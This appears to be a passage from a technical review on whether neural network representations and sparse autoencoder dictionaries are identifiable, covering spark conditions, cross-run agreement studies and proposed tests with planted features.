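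For instance, if two latent variables are exponential and both average 1 within a class, each also has a variance of 1. With one latent variable per neuron, each neuron has an average squared activation of 1 + 1² = 2, for a total of 4 across the two neurons. If the neurons instead mix the variables with weights (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), each neuron still has a variance of 1, but its average rises to 1.4. Its average squared activation is then 1 + 1.4² = 2.96, for a total of 5.92.

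This argument is close to Whittington and colleagues' energy argument, but their nonlinear counterexample doesn't apply here, because exact capacity and the linear readout force the representation to be linear.

The theory assumes that a layer's width equals the number of latent variables. Designers choose the width without knowing that number, so an exact match in a real network would be a coincidence.

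In simulations with five latent variables, every type of network recovered them almost perfectly up to a linear transformation. To measure the match with single neurons, Zhou and Klindt paired each neuron with a latent variable and averaged the correlations, so a perfect match scores 1. Only networks with non-negative activations, trained on sparse, non-negative latent variables, came close to 1, and only slowly. Without weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, three of ten runs scored at least 0.9 within a million updates. With the strongest weight decay they tried, all ten did, and the average score was 0.994.

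They then broke the assumptions one at a time, keeping the strong weight decay. Moderate dependence between the latent variables made little difference. Randomly flipping each latent variable's sign 10% of the time lowered the score to 0.770, and flipping it half the time lowered the score to 0.049.

Networks whose activations could be negative still scored 0.968, even though their outputs were linear and so neither the loss nor the weight decay could favour the neuron axes. A plausible cause is Adam, the optimizer used in these experiments. If so, the simulations don't show that the theorem's energy argument explains why the neurons aligned.

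### Recovering sparse latent variables from mixed neurons

Zhou and Klindt's last theorem allows fewer neurons than latent variables. The latent variables now come before the label, as when someone looks at a photograph and names what it shows. The label depends on them only through n′ weighted sums, A\*z, and at most k latent variables are active at once. The theorem also assumes that no two different sets of sparse latent values give the same sums (the spark condition).

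If the network has at least n′ neurons, the part of its representation that affects predictions is Az, where A discards exactly the same information as A\*. A therefore keeps distinct any sparse values of z that A\* keeps distinct. Anyone who knows A can recover all n latent variables by finding the sparsest z that produces the observed Az, even though every neuron may mix many of them.

Suppose there are three latent variables, z₁, z₂ and z₃, only one of which is active at a time, and two neurons with activations z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃. If the activation vector is (2, 0), then z₁ must be 2. If it is (0, 2), z₂ must be 2, and if it is (2, 2), z₃ must be 2.

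This is consistent with the theorem that a network with too few neurons must have a nonlinear representation, because that theorem compares the number of neurons with n′, the number of sums that the labels depend on, and not with the total number of latent variables. If 16 latent variables affect the labels only through eight sums, eight neurons are enough for a linear representation, and sparsity makes it possible to recover all 16. In this case the task itself combines the variables into eight sums, and the network only preserves those sums. If the labels depended on all 16 variables separately, eight neurons would be too few.

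So the theorem doesn't cover superposition as Elhage and colleagues describe it. Zhou and Klindt suggest that their result explains why sparse autoencoders work, but this explanation applies only to networks with enough neurons to represent everything the labels reveal.

The theorem also assumes that we know A, but for a real network we don't. Zhou and Klindt show how much this matters in simulations with 16 latent variables, eight sums and eight neurons, where one, two or three latent variables are active at a time. When they supplied A, a standard method for finding sparse solutions recovered the latent variables almost perfectly. An ordinary linear map accounted for only about half the variance, as expected when eight numbers describe 16.

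When dictionary learning had to find the directions from the activations alone, the average correlation with the true latent variables was about 0.86 with one variable active at a time. The correlation fell notably as more became active, although the sparse values remained unique in principle. Zhou and Klindt also gave the method the correct number of dictionary entries, which researchers don't normally know. They trained a linear encoder directly on the latent variables, so this simulation doesn't test whether a network can first undo a nonlinear mixture.

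### Tests on models and monkeys

If neurons in different systems recover the same latent variables, the most interpretable neurons should also have the closest counterparts in other systems. Zhou and Klindt tested this by giving each neuron an automatic interpretability score and finding its highest correlation with any neuron in another system.

In all 12 comparisons among four image models (each pair was compared in both directions), neurons that were more interpretable had closer counterparts in the other model. The pattern was weaker in three small language models (GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama), which were given single words as input.

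The monkey data are inconclusive. Zhou and Klindt used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques (110 neurons from one and 58 from the other) viewing 3,200 images. The correlation between interpretability and the closeness of the best match was 0.158 in one direction (p = 0.0986) and 0.135 in the other (p = 0.312). Neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level, and even if both were real, interpretability would account for only about 2% of the variation in how close the match was.

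The results for the models are clearer, but they may have other explanations. A neuron with strong, consistent responses might be both easier to interpret and easier to match, whether or not it represents a single latent variable. Comparing the neurons with random directions that have similar activity would help rule this out. The tests also went beyond the theorems' assumptions. For example, Zhou and Klindt used a layer of the image model VGG-19 that has further nonlinear layers above it.

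### How far the argument reaches

All the theorems about recovering latent variables assume that the data has true ones. Zhou and Klindt call this the largest gap between their theory and real data, and say it may be a philosophical question. For any invertible matrix B, W\*z equals (W\*B⁻¹)(Bz), so the labels don't determine whether the latent variables are z or Bz without sparsity or some other assumption.

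Bushnaq imagines a language model that represents 1,000 animals using 50 attributes. If only one animal appears at a time and the animals' directions differ enough, the sparse-recovery theorem implies that the animals could be identified from the 50 attribute values. But the attributes, which some circuits read, would appear only as mixtures of animals. So sparse recovery might find the sparsest description of the data without recovering all the units that the model uses.

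The theorems also describe networks with the lowest possible loss. Nielsen and colleagues show that their conclusions may not hold for networks that only come close to it, and in Zhou and Klindt's own simulations, the neurons in most runs without weight decay did not align in the available time.

The requirement of a linear readout matters most for interpretability, because researchers usually study a network's middle layers. The log-ratio argument works because only a dot product and softmax separate the representation from the predictions, but an inner layer has further nonlinear layers above it. One network could store a quantity x in an inner layer while another stored x³, and later layers could convert both into the same final representation, even though no linear map would connect the two inner layers. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of inner layers as an open problem.

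Yamins and Nayebi's theorem partly addresses this by extending a linear match at the last layer to earlier layers. It requires networks close to the smallest that can do a hard task, which large language models probably aren't. Yet McCann found that a single rotation maps between residual streams. This is a closer match than these theorems guarantee even for the last layer, where the linear map could also stretch and skew the space. The explanation therefore probably has to include how the models were trained.

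## Whether sparse dictionaries are unique

Basic independent component analysis finds only as many directions as there are dimensions. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary usually has several times more, so there are infinitely many ways to write an activation vector as a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions. Researchers rely on sparsity to single out one of these sums. Whether it does depends on the dictionary, how many of its directions are active at once and, if researchers also have to learn the dictionary, the data.

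### When we know the dictionary

We can write an activation vector as Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions and z lists their strengths. A code z is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. The spark of D is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them with nonzero weights equals zero.

If the spark of D is greater than 2k, no vector has two different k-sparse codes. Suppose z and z′ are k-sparse and Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If z and z′ differed, 2k or fewer columns of D would be linearly dependent, which contradicts the assumption about the spark. Conversely, if 2k or fewer columns are dependent, some weighted sum of them is zero, and moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation gives one vector with two k-sparse codes.

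The earlier example with three latent variables and two neurons used the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). No two lie on one line, but three vectors in a plane are always linearly dependent, so the spark is 3. With one active entry, as in that example, 2k is 2, which is less than the spark, so every code is unique. With two active entries, 2k is 4, which exceeds the spark, and uniqueness fails. For example, the point (2, 1) is twice the first direction plus the second, and also the first direction plus the third. Requiring positive strengths doesn't help, because both sums already have them.

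In n dimensions the spark can be at most n + 1, and randomly chosen directions reach this maximum. With 768 dimensions, codes with up to 384 active entries are therefore unique in a random dictionary, however many directions it has. But this assumes activation vectors are exact weighted sums of dictionary directions. If some directions are almost linearly dependent, a tiny error can change which code fits best.

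Overlaps between directions give a more cautious guarantee. If all directions have length 1 and no two overlap by more than μ, the spark has a lower bound. In a linearly dependent set of s directions, the others must cancel the one with the largest weight, and each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it. So (s − 1)μ is at least 1, and the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. A dictionary of 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions with overlaps of at most 0.2 has a spark of at least 6, which guarantees uniqueness only for codes with at most two active entries. Miller and colleagues also note that overlap determines how sparse the codes have to be.

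### When the dictionary is unknown

Learning the dictionary is harder, because a different dictionary might explain the same data. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give conditions that rule this out, except for changes to the order, scale and sign of the directions. They assume that every data point is exactly Dz for some k-sparse z, that the spark of D is greater than 2k, and that the data covers the possible combinations of active entries. The result applies to any other dictionary that has the same number of directions and explains every point exactly with k-sparse codes, even if that dictionary doesn't satisfy the spark condition.

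With one active entry per point, the proof is short. Suppose the data consists of the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), one on each of the dictionary's three directions in the plane. Any dictionary of three directions that represents each point with one active entry must have a direction through each point. No two of these points lie on the same line through the origin, so the three directions must be the original ones.

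With more active entries, each combination of k directions spans a k-dimensional space, such as a plane when k is 2. Any k points lie in some such space, so Hillar and Sommer use k + 1 random points from every combination. With probability one, k + 1 of them share a k-dimensional space only if they come from the same combination. The rival dictionary has the same number of combinations as the original, so each of its spaces must coincide with one of the original spaces. Spaces that share only one dictionary direction intersect along it, so the directions can be recovered one by one.

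For 16 directions with three active at a time, there are 560 combinations, so 2,240 points are enough. For 4,096 directions with 40 active, the same formula gives about 10^98 points. Hillar and Sommer point out that dictionary learning often succeeds in experiments with less data than their theorems require. The theorems don't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the right dictionary. Hillar and Sommer left noisy data for later work, and *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) addresses it.

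Their paper also describes a dictionary that looked meaningless although its codes were right. Researchers used a random matrix to compress small patches of photographs to half their size, then learned a dictionary from the compressed data. Its directions looked like noise, but when the researchers correlated the codes with the original patches, they recovered the edge-like patterns that dictionary learning finds in uncompressed photographs. So we can't judge whether a dictionary is correct just by how readable its directions look.

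### Agreement is not the same as truth

If separate training runs produce different directions, they can't all have found the ones the network uses. One run might be right by luck, but the method can be trusted to find those directions only if its runs agree.

Agreement between runs isn't enough to show that a dictionary is correct, since a method that always returned the neuron axes would agree with itself perfectly. Runs can also agree because they started from the same place. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the public collection Gemma Scope used the same random seed. They suspect that this helps explain why another study found similar features in neighbouring layers. In the example of coloured shapes, every run could learn "red circle" and "blue square"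 even if the later layers use colour and shape separately.

### Do separate runs agree?

Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries one to one to maximize average similarity. An entry counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

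In Pythia-160M, a small language model, two dictionaries of 32,768 entries had 42% of their entries in common. In Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 entries shared only 30%. Chance would produce far less agreement, because the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.15. But we would expect much more agreement if each training run had found the model's one true list of features.

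Across nine training runs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. Some of these entries were easy to interpret. One entry without a close match responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher with only one dictionary would probably miss many interpretable features.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. Using TopK autoencoders with 16,384 entries on Pythia-160M, they found an average similarity of 0.80 between matched directions. About 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. A language model rated how similar the descriptions of such pairs were in meaning, giving them 8.28 out of 10, compared with about 2 for the worst-matched pairs. Agreement was much higher for entries that were active more often, averaging 0.51 for the rarest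 and 0.96 for the most common.

Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between dictionaries from ReLU autoencoders than from TopK ones, while Song and colleagues found the most with TopK and a close variant. Song and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and a different part of the model, and for each type of autoencoder they chose the settings that gave the most agreement. Their results show how much agreement careful tuning can produce, so a typical pair of dictionaries may agree much less.

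Song and colleagues also used artificial data with known features to test whether autoencoders that agree between runs also recover the true features. The data had 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. TopK autoencoders matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard autoencoders. For each type, agreement between runs was close to the similarity with the true directions.

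When the dictionary had 160 entries for 80 true features, similarity to the true directions was 0.95 but agreement between runs was only 0.77. Several entries could match the same feature, and different runs filled the spare entries differently. Low agreement between runs can therefore make an oversized dictionary look worse than it is. When the dictionary had only 80 entries for 800 features, similarity fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60.

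### Changing the size of the dictionary

Even if all runs with one dictionary size agreed, runs with another size might give a different answer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for the same layer of GPT-2 small. They inserted entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured how well the resulting dictionaries reconstructed the activations.

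Adding entries from the larger dictionary that were unlike any in the smaller one usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had lacked some information. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding entries that resembled existing ones usually made the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. Replacing the old entries with the new ones fixed this.

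Larger dictionaries also combined features. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of a 49,152-entry dictionary. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the correct entry from five options 73% of the time. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the larger dictionary's entries are not just sums of simpler ones.

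If a combination such as "blue square" is the sum of "blue" and "square", a dictionary that contains all three has a spark of at most 3. Codes with two active entries are then no longer unique, because a blue square can be coded with one entry or two. Leaving out "blue square" avoids this, but the model may use both the combination and its parts, as in Bushnaq's example of animals and attributes. Hillar and Sommer's theorem doesn't determine which dictionary is right, because it applies only when the dictionaries being compared have the same size and sparsity.

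### Tests with random directions and known features

Sparse autoencoders often score well on standard tests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that partly random ones score nearly as well as fully trained ones. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values. In another, they did the same to the encoder, which determines what activates each entry. In a third, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They trained all three versions on activations from language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B.

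| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of entries | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. Its limit allows a direction that is 0.8 times a random direction plus 0.6 times a learned one, and 0.6 is a large overlap in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Good scores for this version therefore show that the scores can't establish uniqueness, but not that training learned nothing. Matching entries in two such dictionaries with different random starts would typically have an overlap of only about 0.36, even if their learned parts were the same, so Paulo and Belrose would count almost none of them as shared.

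Korznikov and colleagues also built test data from 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The spark of these random directions is 101, which is high enough to make codes with up to 50 active entries unique, so a unique answer existed but training usually failed to find it.

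In real models, researchers can test for concepts they already know. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Simple classifiers could predict all four almost perfectly from the sparse codes of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, which suggests that the autoencoders recovered the concepts up to a linear transformation. But the autoencoders didn't isolate each concept in a single entry. Predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten entries, and changing the single best entry for one concept often affected others. This doesn't prove that the dictionaries are wrong, because the models themselves may use finer concepts than "tense" or "sentiment".

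### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Most comparisons between runs cover only the dictionary's directions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, also compare the codes. They call a sparse autoencoder nearly identifiable if separate runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give almost the same directions and almost the same codes, apart from order and sign.

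Their first theorem shows that a stable dictionary can still allow different codes. A version of their construction has four directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894), and two active entries per code. One encoder could always use the first two directions, so it would encode the point (3, 3) with two strengths of 3. Another could always use the last two, so it would encode the same point with two strengths of 2.24. Both reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, but their codes have no active entries in common.

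For any sparsity k of at least 2, provided there are at least k dimensions and k + 2 directions, the general theorem states that there is a dictionary for which every continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well. If the data contains the ambiguous directions, the two encoders activate different entries for some inputs. The proof uses a dictionary whose directions all lie in a k-dimensional space, unlike those of real dictionaries. So the theorem shows that this failure is possible, but not that it is common.

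### A condition that allows for errors

To rule out this failure, Nelson and colleagues start from the restricted isometry property, a standard condition in signal processing. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z, where ‖z‖ is the length of z. In other words, the dictionary nearly preserves the lengths of sparse codes.

If this holds for all 2k-sparse vectors with δ below 1, the spark must be greater than 2k, because D maps no nonzero 2k-sparse vector to zero. The property also limits how much two approximate codes can differ. If two k-sparse codes z and z′ both reconstruct an activation vector to within ε, then Dz and Dz′ differ by at most 2ε, so the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). This bound is about 2.8ε when δ is 0.5 and 20ε when δ is 0.99.

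Checking every combination of entries is impossible for a large dictionary, so the *approximate* restricted isometry property requires the inequality only for combinations that come from the data. For any two inputs, the dictionary must nearly preserve the length of every code that uses only entries active for at least one of them. The guarantee then applies only to data like the training data.

Their second theorem says that two autoencoders have nearly the same directions and codes if both satisfy this condition and have small enough reconstruction errors. The data must also be varied enough. For each entry, some pair of observed combinations must share that entry and no other, any two entries must sometimes occur in separate combinations, and the strengths within a combination must vary in every dimension. The theorem also assumes that the data is bounded and that the strengths are the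 best possible for the chosen entries. Like Hillar and Sommer, they prove this by matching the spaces that combinations span and then finding single directions where those spaces meet. When they checked the proof in Lean with GPT-6 Astra's help, they found that one assumption about variety was too weak and fixed it.

However, the theorem applies only when reconstruction errors are very small. With 40 active entries, its formula allows an error of at most about 1% of the length of the longest activation vector, even in the best case. The autoencoders that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had typical errors of about 40%. The theorem therefore helps explain what makes codes stable, but it doesn't guarantee that these autoencoders' codes are stable.

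### Three changes to the autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK autoencoder, adding them one at a time:

- AbsTopK keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. A standard TopK autoencoder may need two opposite directions to represent a property that can be positive or negative, and opposite directions overlap as much as possible.
- iSAE adds a penalty on overlaps between directions that might be active together. For each input, it takes the 2k highest-scoring entries by absolute value and penalises the squared overlaps between them. Miller and colleagues' penalty, by contrast, applies to directions whether or not they are likely to be active together.
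- iSAE-ME also replaces the one-step encoder with one that revises its code five times. A one-step encoder can choose the wrong entries when directions overlap, as in the pentagon example, where two active features made a third look active.

They tested these on artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, on Pythia-160M, and on the image model DINOv2. Each dictionary had 4,096 entries, with 40 active at a time. In the table, "dictionary agreement" is the average similarity between matched directions from two runs. "Code agreement" is the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

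| Data | Model | Reconstruction error | Dictionary agreement | Code agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Artificial | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| Artificial | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| Artificial | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
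| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

All three changes together made the runs agree almost perfectly on the artificial data. But the comparison puts TopK at a disadvantage, because the artificial strengths could be negative and TopK would have needed twice as many directions to represent them. On a harder artificial data set, whose true directions formed clusters, iSAE-ME reached a code agreement of 0.873, compared with 0.149 for TopK.

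The gains on real models were smaller and less consistent. On Pythia, allowing negative strengths raised the number of active entries shared by two runs from about 23 of 40 to about 31, but slightly worsened reconstruction. The overlap penalty then lowered code agreement on Pythia and raised it on DINOv2. Better reconstruction doesn't reliably bring more agreement, since the five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction on both models but the least agreement, below even that of the original TopK.

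Nelson and colleagues also computed codes from the learned dictionaries with a separate algorithm that adds one entry at a time. On the first artificial data set, this raised AbsTopK's code agreement from 0.487 to 0.914, so the dictionary was good and the encoder was limiting agreement. But on Pythia, it lowered agreement from 0.631 to 0.398. The researchers suspect that training is the main remaining obstacle on real data, although their dictionaries may also have been too small.

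### What would settle the matter

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, advises researchers to report how stable a dictionary is across random seeds and to present it as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features. This advice is sensible for now, but a better test could show when a stronger claim is justified.

Researchers could plant known features in a real model's activations. They would choose several thousand directions, link each to a property of the text, and add that direction to the activations whenever the property occurs. Some features should be rare, some should often occur together, and some should be combinations of others. The researchers would then know some of the features a dictionary should find, while the rest of the data stayed realistic.

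Researchers could train several autoencoders on activations with planted features, using different starting weights and dictionary sizes, and compare both the directions and the codes. It would be most useful to learn whether the runs agree more about entries that match planted features than about entries that match nothing. If so, even for rare features, then agreement about the model's own features would be good evidence that those features are in the activations. Partly random autoencoders, used as a control, should not show this difference in agreement.

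If the autoencoders missed the planted features, the method would be at fault. If they recovered the planted features but disagreed about everything else, the more likely explanation would be that the model's own activations aren't sparse sums of fixed directions, for instance because some features are curved. If they recovered the planted features and agreed about the rest, researchers would still have to change the activations along each agreed direction, one at a time, to find out whether later layers use it.
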